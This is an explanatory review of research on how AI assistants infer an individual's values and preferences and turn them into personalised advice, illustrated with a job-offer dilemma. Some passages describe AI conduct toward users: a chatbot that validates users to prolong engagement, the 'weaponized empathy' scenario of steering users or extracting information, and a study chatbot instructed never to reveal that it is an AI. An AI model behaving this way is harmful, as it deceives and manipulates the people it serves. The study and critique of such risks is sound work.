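Collecting more answers may not show which weights are real. Chen and colleagues cite later work by Slovic for the idea that people often construct their preferences when someone asks about them. If so, the person may not have had a settled trade-off between salary and the relationship before the assistant asked. Baron's advice to ask in more than one way still helps, because the person can then explain what they were thinking about each time. They may realise that they forgot their partner while working out a salary, or their debts while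 thinking about their partner.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Some researchers reconcile conflicting evidence by modelling a person as two selves. A reflective self makes plans and knows what is worthwhile, while an impulsive self gives in to temptation. An assistant using this model treats a considered decision as evidence of what the person values, and a lapse mostly as evidence of what tempts them.

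*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses such a model to study people who interact with an algorithm, such as a video site or a chatbot. The reflective self decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm optimises for longer engagement. In one example, a therapy chatbot keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

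Someone worried about the job offer could easily spend every evening hearing from the chatbot that their partner is being unfair. Planning a conversation with the partner would help them more, but that might take only ten minutes. If the chatbot judges what they want by time spent, it will conclude that they want sympathy.

To correct this, the person has to turn down the tempting conversations, and so give up whatever comfort they provide, until the chatbot offers something better. Shirali works out when this sacrifice is worthwhile. In the hardest case, other users' behaviour has taught the algorithm to favour tempting content, and one kind of user cannot easily change that. Such users will resist only if the number of interactions they effectively plan for is greater than:

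value of the better content / (value of the better content − value of the tempting content)

If the planning conversation is worth 10 to this person and the sympathetic one is worth 8, they have to look more than 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead to hold out for the planning conversation. If the sympathetic one is worth 9, they have to look more than 10 ahead. The closer the tempting option is in value to the better one, the more patience holding out takes. People who lack this patience accept the tempting content, and the algorithm keeps supplying it.

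A small signal that takes some effort, such as clicking an extra button, makes resistance easier. Suppose the click takes 1 unit of effort, and sympathetic conversations last twice as long as planning ones. Under Shirali's formula, the user then needs to look ahead 3.5 interactions instead of 5. The button lets people tell the algorithm that they want something else without refusing the tempting content every time.

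Shirali's results are mathematical and include no tests with people. The model assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them, but the studies of emails and chatbot answers give some reason to doubt this. The model also assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

Two-self models depend on identifying which self is behind a statement or choice, and on the reflective self being right. The person's two moves might have been impulsive responses to flattery, or the most carefully considered decisions of their life. Asking how long they took to decide would help to tell which. But people can also think carefully and still settle on whatever answer sounds most respectable. If the person feels dread every time they picture the new city, the dread may be better evidence than a tidy list of reasons to go. Some apparent conflicts between two selves are really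 conflicts between what a person values at different times.

### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, proposes keeping the conflicting evidence and combining it. His method starts from partial preferences, which are simple comparisons a person makes within their own picture of a situation, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor when nothing else changes. An AI system would collect these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, weight each by how strongly the person holds it, and combine them into one utility function.

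Armstrong also includes meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to want less money. They raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts objects into bins. The robot has some preferences about where objects sit on a conveyor belt, but a stronger meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The method therefore reduces the weight of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero.

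An obvious objection is that the result depends on the order in which the system combines the preferences. Suppose the person with the job offer makes three statements, with these weights:

- They want more money (0.6).
- They want to care less about money (0.5).
- They suspect that this wish comes from their parents' disapproval of wealth, and they don't want their parents' attitudes to decide what they want (0.4).

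The second statement counts against the first, and the third against the second. Armstrong's earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives a rule that applies here. The system goes through the statements in some order, adjusts each one's weight using only those it has already processed, and never lets a weight fall below zero.

| Order | Final weight on money |
|---|---|
| Money comes before the wish to care less about it (three of the six possible orders) | 0.6 |
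| The wish comes before both money and the doubt about parents (two orders) | 0.1 |
| The doubt about parents, then the wish, then money (one order) | 0.5 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.42 |

In the last of these orders, for example, the doubt reduces the wish from 0.5 to 0.1, and the wish then reduces money from 0.6 to 0.5.

Armstrong addresses the problem of order by averaging across orders, so that no single order decides the result. His later version instead works through the preferences by level, from the most abstract meta-preferences down to the ordinary ones. For this person, using the same statements and statement weights, the average gives money a weight of 0.42 and the later version gives it 0.5. If everything other than money favours staying by 0.45, the average leads to a recommendation to stay and the later version leads to a recommendation to move.

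The rule for adding up partial preferences can cause problems even without meta-preferences. In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, Armstrong reports that his previous rule failed because it could give two options equal scores even though the person had ranked one above the other in the only direct comparison between them.

Armstrong's more general reply is that the method needs to be adequate, not elegant. He considers a method adequate if it doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and if it gives any strong value a strong influence unless the person's other values oppose it. Many different rules might pass this test. He thinks people who look for an elegant solution tend to end up with a theory that ignores large parts of what humans care about.

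This is a good reply for the problem Armstrong mainly has in mind, where a very powerful AI system acts on the utility function it has constructed and avoiding disaster matters most. It is much less helpful for the job offer, because neither staying nor moving would be a disaster. Both recommendations in the example are adequate, and the person still has to choose one.

Meta-preferences may also be unreliable. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that people are poor sources of principles for combining their preferences, and often suggest ones that would be disastrous in practice. A commenter on *A theory of human values* also worried about letting each person's own meta-preferences determine their final values, though less so for someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Few people asking for career advice have thought that hard about how their wishes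 should fit together, so their meta-preferences may be no more stable than their answers about salary.

Armstrong recognises that an AI system can create the preference it then records by how it presents an unfamiliar choice. In one of his examples, a person turns against liposuction after hearing it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but would have approved if told that it lets efficient people optimise. He suggests estimating how the person's views would develop without undue influence from the AI system, but says that defining this kind of natural development is a critical problem he has yet to solve.

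He is also unsure what to do about people who reject any account of their values because a machine produced it. An adviser can partly avoid this difficulty because it doesn't have to reduce a person's values to a single utility function. It can tell the person that their wish to earn more conflicts with their wish to care less about money, and that the recommendation depends on which wish they endorse.

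When a person's stated priorities conflict with their past choices, AI models differ in which they follow. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both a person's past choices and that person's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Someone who says their relationship comes first but has moved twice for work could therefore get different advice from different companies' models. Before recommending anything, the assistant should tell them about the conflict and ask whether the moves are a pattern they want to continue or break.

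## Building a value profile from conversations and survey answers

A value profile records how much each of a fixed list of values matters to one person. An assistant could build one from survey answers or from past conversations, such as months of complaints about work, rent and a partner. It would then have fewer questions to ask when the person wants advice on a decision such as a job offer. The main difficulty is checking that the profile describes this person, because a description of people in general can look almost as accurate.

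### From chat logs to scores

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, built profiles of 20 people in their twenties using a method they call VAPT, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Each person chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. They sent it 159 messages on average, about everything from hobbies to burnout. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then analysed the logs:

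1. It read each log in short stretches and listed the topics that came up.
2. The system merged topics with nearly the same meaning.
3. The model linked each topic to areas of life such as work or people, rated how positively the person talked about it, and attached its reasoning and the relevant messages.
4. In a separate step, it answered every item of the Portrait Values Questionnaire as if it were the person, giving a score, a confidence level and evidence from the chats.

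Suppose the person with the job offer once wrote, "I drove two hours to fix my sister's boiler." The model might list this under "people" as "helping family". It might also give a 5 to the questionnaire item about taking care of people close to you, and cite the message. Scoring the answers in the usual way then gives a profile in the same form as one from an ordinary questionnaire.

The model can also use the chats to predict answers to new questions. Yun and her colleagues had it answer five questions as each participant would, including three the participant had written, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how the model had produced it. On the questions participants had written, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on the 19 scores from their real questionnaire averaged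 4.62. Answers meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.27. These ratings reflect style as well as substance, so familiar phrasing could have raised them.

### How well the scores matched

The participants had also filled in the questionnaire themselves. The model gave the same score as they did 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Across the 19 values, its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.58.

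Coming within one point is not hard on a six-point scale. If someone answered 5, then 4, 5 and 6 all count, so a random guess would succeed half the time. This measure can be misleading, as the results for independence of thought show. The model came within one point 74.6% of the time, among its best results, but its weighted kappa was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Nearly everyone probably rated independence of thought highly, so the model could come close without telling one person from another. Its kappa was higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

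The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect its training data caused this. In the job-offer case, the same bias would lead the assistant to overestimate the appeal of a new city and underestimate the wish for a settled life, and so to recommend moving too readily.

The model made some errors by treating silence as indifference. One participant had rated his country's security 5, but the model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. When he read this explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. An assistant should record "no evidence" separately from a low score, and ask about any value that matters to the decision. The model made other errors by reading too much into a detail, as when it cited one man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being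 wealthy.

Readers can see different values in the same remark, even a clear one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which of the Schwartz values they saw in social media posts. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Agreement among people was low overall, and agreement between people and an off-the-shelf language model was even lower.

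Epstein and colleagues then trained a model on these ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of that person's own ratings. People agreed with its predictions more than with other people. The participants were judging other people's posts, but an assistant could adapt the method by asking users what a few of their own remarks show about their values. For example, a user who mentions driving two hours to fix a sister's boiler might have done it out of devotion to her or to avoid paying a plumber.

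### Convinced participants and "weaponized empathy"

By the end of the VAPT study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. When they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, five preferred the model's chart to the one based on their questionnaire answers. Some had misread questions, and one said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of the scale.

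Their agreement is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate. The man who doubted his own view of national security had read a fluent explanation based on no evidence. Yun and colleagues say they measured how people perceived the profiles, not whether the profiles were accurate.

They are more worried that a convincing system could be used for "weaponized empathy", meaning responses that sound caring and understanding but are designed to steer people or extract information from them. A system could represent someone's values perfectly and still work against their interests. For example, an assistant run by a recruitment firm might learn that a person wants above all to be a good partner, and then present a job that requires moving as a way to provide for the couple.

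Yun and colleagues address the objection that people also use what they know about one another to persuade. They reply that people have long experience of judging human motives such as status, affection and money, and that a friend who manipulates others risks their own reputation. A chatbot does not face that risk, and its users cannot inspect the objectives its developers gave it.

The study did not test whether a chatbot could manipulate anyone this way, so the warning is a prediction. But Day already had some of the features such manipulation would need. Its instructions were never to identify itself as an AI. Before each session, another model analyzed the earlier chats and wrote a strategy for Day, and in one version of this step it looked for the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The purpose was friendly conversation, but a company could use the same information to sell something.

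Yun and colleagues propose separating emotional support from suggestions and letting users see the system's reasoning. They acknowledge that seeing the reasoning has a limit, because their participants could read the model's explanations but had no way to tell whether those explanations served their interests.

### How a model can be 75% accurate without knowing the person

Suppose that 75 out of 100 people would stay in their city and 25 would move to another for a better job. A model that predicts "stay" for everyone is 75% accurate, but it uses no information about any of them and is wrong about all 25 who would move.

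A second model uses each person's profile. It identifies 20 of the 25 who would go, but also wrongly predicts that 25 of the other 75 would. That makes it right about 20 + 50 of the 100 people, an accuracy of 70%. It is less accurate than the first model but far more useful to an adviser, because 44% of the people it predicts will go would do so, compared with 9% of those it predicts will stay.

Researchers can show the difference by shuffling the profiles, so that each model predicts a person's answer from someone else's data. The first model would still score 75%, while the second would fall to about 53%.

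An early test on real people produced a similar result. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, studied what they call individualistic value reasoning, which means inferring one person's values from some of their views and predicting their other views. They converted answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Models read up to 200 statements from one person and then chose which of several new statements that person would agree with. The test covered 800 people. These are the results when the options were broad, such as being satisfied or dissatisfied with life:

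| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among people with similar views | 73.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

The 200 statements helped GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but its predictions were still slightly worse than those of a method that gives everyone the same answer. Matching people with others who held similar views gave much better predictions, so the statements did contain useful information, most of which GPT-4o missed. Adding demographics to a person's statements barely helped GPT-4o, as Jiang and colleagues also found.

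### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and answers as that person would. Many studies of twins use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. The questions took each person nearly two and a half hours.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, asked their twins the same questions, and compared 164 outcomes. Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale, not the share of exact matches. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

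| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of personal answers showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduce who scores higher than whom.

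The two measures can give different results, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics give both a 3, while twins built from full data give 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. An assistant could use that to compare people, but to advise one of them it would also need to know how strongly that person feels, which both kinds of twin get wrong.

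The twins' answers also differed less from one another than people's answers did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. An assistant with this problem would underestimate whatever is unusual about its user, such as a willingness to give up most of their income for work they love.

The problem persisted with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The twins also tended to give more rational answers than people did, much as the models in Liu and colleagues' study overestimated people's rationality. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so the users whose views are hardest to guess may get the worst profiles.

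*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Digital twins could reproduce the average results of experiments while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers needed to survey.

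Twins can do much better on some questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy, on the same closeness measure, was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the average in Peng and colleagues' study. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, which probably made them easier to predict than questions from new studies. Predicting someone's first decision about leaving a partner behind is more like predicting their answers in a new study.

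### Selecting the right information

Two later studies used Twin-2K-500 to test whether better-organised information improves twins. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, August 2026) had GPT-5.4 nano predict whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a given price. One version received each person's full survey history. The other received only seven answers, about restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, with written rules for when each answer should matter. The system had learned which answers to select and what rules to apply from other people and products.

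The shorter version was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the full history. When people answered the same questions again later, the shorter version was right 62.6% of the time and the full history 55.8%. People's own two sets of answers agreed 85% of the time, so both versions were far from the best accuracy one could expect.

A further test by Deng and colleagues suggests that little of this accuracy depends on the person. They trained a decision tree, a short series of simple checks, on real purchase answers. Given the same seven answers and some facts about each product, it scored 65.8%, better than the language model. It scored exactly the same with the wrong people's answers, because its predictions depended only on the products. A second tree, which used two summary scores for each person, reached 68.5% with the right people's scores and 65.2% with shuffled ones, a difference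 of about three percentage points.

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, which followed in November, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) divided each of 100 people's histories into background, ways of making decisions, and what the person values. This profile beat the raw history by 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with another. Most of the gain came from the part on what people value. Letting the model speculate more freely when writing the profile made no detectable difference, so an assistant has good reason to stay close to what the person has said.

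The gains are small and come mostly from questions about buying products. If each of the study's 17 tasks counts equally, only one of the two models still shows a significant overall improvement. The values part of the profile also included budgets and earlier answers about what people would pay, which naturally help predict purchases. Ye and colleagues therefore provide little evidence that a list of broad values would help predict how someone will respond to a job offer.

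A model can have a low average error and still fail to predict individuals, as another November study shows. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as each person. For openness to experience, measured from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a typical population, so GPT-4 appeared to have learned something from the posts.

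Di Cursi and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and three smaller models could estimate people's openness from their posts. Two of the smaller models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any posts, and giving the models more of a person's posts did not consistently help. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model could do well by giving everyone a high score. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. All four models are well behind current ones, but any study that reports only average error can have the same problem.

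When an assistant advises someone on a job offer, a developer could check whether the user's value profile affects the recommendation by repeating the request with another user's profile. If the recommendation rarely changes across many users and decisions, the assistant is giving everyone much the same advice and only appears to personalise it.

### The privacy cost

In the VAPT study, 70% of participants said they did not feel uneasy about seeing AI analyse their conversations, but 85% were concerned about companies creating value profiles. The difference makes sense because a profile that helps someone think about a job offer could also show an employer how little extra pay they would accept. A wrong profile could also do harm if a lender or an employer relied on a conclusion drawn from a trivial detail in a conversation.

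The profiles also cover people who never agreed to take part. One participant talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits. Yun and colleagues call these records shadow profiles. Anyone who asks for advice about moving away from a partner will probably reveal a lot about the partner, who cannot see or correct what the assistant infers.

A company may not need conversations to build a value profile. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the German survey because it resembles the data that firms already hold in customer databases, loyalty programmes and repeated surveys. People who gave that information for one purpose may not expect a company to use it to predict their views on something else.

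Data can also remain available long after the people who shared it might want it gone. The Facebook posts in Di Cursi and colleagues' study come from MyPersonality, an app whose users volunteered their posts and personality scores for research. Its creators withdrew the dataset around 2018 because of privacy concerns, but posts from 250 users are still public, and researchers were using them in 2026.

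Yun and colleagues argue that users should be able to see what a system infers about them and about others, set limits on it and withdraw their consent. Collecting less data would also help. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins improved with more data, with diminishing returns, but Deng and colleagues' model did better with seven relevant answers than with hundreds. For the job offer, an assistant could ask permission to use only past conversations about work, money and the relationship, show the person what it inferred, and delete the profile once they have decided.

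## Using a value profile to give advice

An assistant needs more than an accurate value profile to give advice. The profile of the person with the job offer consists of scores on the 19 Schwartz values, several of which have little to do with changing jobs. The assistant still has to pick out the values that matter for this decision, work out how well each option would serve them, and write an answer that reflects both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a system that picks the values and shapes the answer, but it leaves the language model to work out how well each option would serve those values.

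### Choosing two values

The system first has a language model rate how relevant each value is to the question. A rating of 1 means the value is central, 0.5 means the question touches on it, and 0 means it is irrelevant. If every rating is 0, as with a purely factual question, the system ignores the profile. Otherwise it gives each value a score:

s = u × r

Here r is the relevance rating and u is the value's score in the user's Schwartz profile, which is negative for anything they rate below their own average. Suppose three values are relevant to the job offer:

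| Value | Importance (u) | Relevance (r) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Achievement | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Caring | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The system keeps the two highest scores, so the advice should emphasize caring and security. Security is this person's top priority in general, but it scores lower than caring because it is only slightly relevant to the question. Achievement is central to the question but unimportant to the person, so the system prompts the model to de-emphasize it.

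As published, the formula always picks two values. If the user rates only one relevant value above their average, the second will be either irrelevant to the question or fairly unimportant to them, yet the prompt will describe it as something they value strongly. The relevance ratings are the same for every user, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge as a limitation. For someone whose family has lived in the same town for generations, moving may be mostly a question of tradition. If the model rates tradition's relevance as 0, the multiplication removes it, however much the person cares about it.

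A bigger problem is that the formula ignores how much each option would affect each value. The additive model multiplied each weight by an option's score, but u × r includes no score for staying or moving. Suppose the partner wants to stay and the present job is safe. Caring and security are then both reasons to stay. If the partner is eager to leave and the present employer is about to cut staff, both are reasons to move. Each value could have the same importance and relevance in both cases, so the assistant would get the same instructions. It might still work out the right answer from the details, or it might treat "caring" as a reason to stay whatever the partner wants.

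### Steering the answer

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways to make an answer reflect the selected values. The simplest is a prompt that defines the two values to stress and names up to two relevant ones to play down.

Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The researchers ran the model on pairs of answers, one expressing a value and one not, and recorded how these numbers differed. Adding that difference to the numbers while the model writes pushes its answer towards the value.

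The third method trains a small add-on for each value, which makes the model more likely to give answers that express that value without changing the original model. The researchers also combined activation steering and the add-ons with the prompt.

For the test, language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The researchers took the profiles of 959 Americans who had completed the questionnaire and chose 152 that differed as much as possible from one another. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with every profile on 132 dilemmas held back from training. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and the researchers compared those ratings with the user's priorities. GPT-4o scored the logic of the answers from 1 to 5.

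| What the model received | Correlation with the user's priorities | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| That prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| That prompt and the trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics were almost useless, and a few selected values worked better than all 19. Much of that advantage came from the part of the selected-values prompt about what to play down. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that part, the correlation fell to about 0.30, hardly better than with the full profile. An assistant therefore seems to need to know which relevant value to play down, as well as which ones to prioritize.

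Self-enhancement values, such as achievement, power and wealth, were the hardest to steer towards. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation for people who valued dominance most rose from −0.08 without personalisation to 0.26 with the selected-values prompt. For people who cared most about everyone's welfare, it rose from 0.15 to 0.42. The prompt raised the correlation at least as much for the first group, but from a lower starting point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models' default answers are cautious and considerate of others, which would put ambitious users at a disadvantage.

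### Right values, wrong facts

These correlations measure whether an answer expresses the right values, but not whether its facts are correct or whether the user would be better off following it.

A user has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. They deliver medication to older neighbours and feed their sister's newborn twins late in the evening. They say others could take over these tasks, but "it would be a scramble" and might cause some small but real harms. Achievement, independence and control of resources rank highest in their profile.

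The model advised staying at home when it had no profile, but taking the residency when it was given the profile in any form. However, the answer from the selected-values prompt justified leaving by saying that "it seems that there are arrangements in place" for the people who depend on the user. The user had described no such arrangements. The answer fits the user's priorities well, but this error makes the choice look easier.

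The logic score is meant to catch mistakes like this, because the judge checks whether the reasoning uses facts from the user's message. It can't catch a false belief that the user shares, such as thinking that a new employer is financially sound. The score may also penalise some values unfairly. GPT-4o scored answers from the trained add-ons at 3.41, while 52 human raters scored a sample of them at 3.88, much closer to the 4.10 they gave ordinary answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the judge may partly have been marking answers down for self-interested advice rather than bad arguments.

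Human readers also noticed less personalisation than the correlations suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values, the prompt raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The researchers did not ask people to rate the values in answers from the two stronger methods.

Two of the test's instructions would be bad for a real adviser to follow. The model had to recommend one side clearly even when the options were close, which makes answers easier to score but prevents the model from telling someone that both options are reasonable. It also had to avoid naming the values behind its advice, but a person can correct an assumption such as "security matters more to you than achievement" only if the adviser states it.

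### Scoring the options

In *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a small network adds the step that u × r leaves out. It rates how each possible action would affect each value, from −1 for strong harm to +1 for strong benefit. The six values are curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The network learned from about 12,000 household scenarios written and rated by GPT-4 and reviewed by four people.

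The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. Because people tend to avoid extreme ratings, the system stretches them, so that 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12. It then adjusts each action's rating to fit the user:

adjusted rating = 0.7 × rating + 0.3 × (1 − the gap between the rating's size and the value's importance)

Finally, it compares the actions in pairs on every value, gives more weight to the values the user cares about, and ranks the actions by how well they do against the others.

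The second part of the adjustment uses the size of a rating but ignores whether it is positive or negative, so harm can count less than an equal benefit. If intimacy has an importance of 0.9, an action rated 0 is adjusted to 0.03, one rated +0.9 to 0.93, and one rated −0.9 to −0.33. The helpful action ends up 0.90 above the neutral one, but the harmful action ends up only 0.36 below it. In the job offer, the system would count damage to the relationship less than half as much as an equal improvement, even though the person cares a great deal about the relationship.

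Luo and colleagues tested the system on 40 people, who rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 household situations.

| Method | Similarity of rankings | First choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the person's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The similarity figures make the rankings seem more alike than they are. The measure averages the overlap between two rankings' top one, top two, top three and so on, down to the whole list, where the overlap is always complete. Even a random ranking would average more than 50%. The first-choice figures are easier to interpret. In more than half of cases, ValuePilot's top-ranked action differed from the person's.

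The person's ratings clearly helped, but perhaps less than the last row suggests. Removing them made all six values count equally, so some of the loss may come from ignoring what people in general care about. Giving the system another participant's ratings, as with the shuffled profiles in the previous section, would separate the two effects.

Participants were also asked to let their stated values guide their rankings, which probably made those rankings easier to predict than everyday choices. About half the participants were students.

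For someone weighing a job offer, the most useful part of ValuePilot may be its intermediate table of ratings, because the person can correct it. If the assistant shows them that it rated moving −0.6 for intimacy, they can reply that their partner has decided to come too. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system doesn't produce such a table.

### What a model recommends when it knows little

Few people complete a 57-item values questionnaire before asking a chatbot for advice. When an assistant has no value profile and few details, its recommendation depends more on the leanings it picked up in training. The residency example suggests that those leanings favour duty to others, but a larger study of real dilemmas found nearly the opposite.

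In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each dilemma's two options, and the researchers sorted these values into four broad groups. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose an option, and counted how often the models favored each group when it conflicted with another.

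Care and connection won least often with all three models. Its average winning rate was lower than that of exploration and growth by 0.125 for GPT-4o, 0.159 for DeepSeek and 0.199 for Gemini. For example, a gap of 0.125 could mean that growth won 55% of its conflicts and care won 42.5%. The gaps were wider in the careers forum, at 0.181, 0.205 and 0.239, and growth's winning rate there was also 0.134 to 0.176 higher than that of security and stability. If moving offers growth and staying protects the relationship, the models' leanings would favour moving.

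The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated the values expressed in written advice, while Chen and colleagues recorded only which option a model picked. A model could write warmly about the partner and still recommend the job. The dilemmas also differed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept only those in which both sides were about equally defensible, but people posting on Reddit may be asking whether to stay loyal to someone who treats them badly. Choosing against connection would then be reasonable. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of human advisers, so we can't tell from their results whether the models undervalue care or are responding sensibly to the posts.

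Earlier work also found that models differ in the values they favour. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2025) tested models on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas and found that they tended to favour care over loyalty and self-expression over survival. But they differed on truthfulness, which GPT-4-turbo tended to choose and Mixtral-8x7B tended to neglect. Someone who asks whether to tell their partner about a job offer before accepting it could therefore get different advice from different models, even if they give each one the same description of the situation.

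Chiu and her colleagues also found that users could not effectively change a model's priorities with instructions. But Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, shifted the values in a model's text using only a prompt, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did later. These results are compatible if a prompt changes the reasons a model gives more easily than the option it chooses. An assistant could then give every user the same default advice and justify it with each user's favourite values. A developer would notice this only by changing the profile, keeping the decision the same, and comparing the recommendations.

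All these models are well behind current ones, whose leanings may differ. Training methods could produce new leanings as well as remove old ones. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) suggests safety training as one plausible reason models tend to validate users, hedge and avoid harm when giving advice.

### How wording changes financial advice

A model can also guess what someone wants from how they write. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing, then simulated people's lives from age 22. Each year, a simulated person gave GPT-5.2 a prompt from a participant of similar age, income and employment status, with the financial details updated, and followed its advice exactly.

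The advice was mostly sensible. It led nearly everyone to build up savings and invest in diversified share funds. But it relied heavily on rules of thumb, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. That share fell to 19% when the researchers gave the model each person's full financial details and asked for exact figures. After a job loss, the model advised cutting spending by about as much as income had fallen, even for people with enough savings to avoid such a cut.

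The researchers then repeated the simulation using prompts from one group at a time. Pay, job losses and investment returns stayed the same, so only the prompts and the model's answers could cause differences between runs.

| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.9 percentage points less in shares |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.6 points less in shares |
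| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Lower recommended saving |

Women used words such as "family" and "grocery" more often in their prompts, while men used "strategy" and "crypto", according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026). To separate the effects of wording and gender, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The model recommended putting 0.96 percentage points less in diversified share funds in response to women's prompts than to men's prompts with the same label. Labelling the same prompt as a woman's rather than a man's lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Labels for race made essentially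 no difference.

These effects are small compared with the model's own inconsistency. When the researchers sent identical prompts five times, the recommended share of investments in equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Someone who asks twice could easily get answers that differ by more than the average gap between men and women. But a consistent lean in one direction adds up over the years, whereas random variation tends to cancel out.

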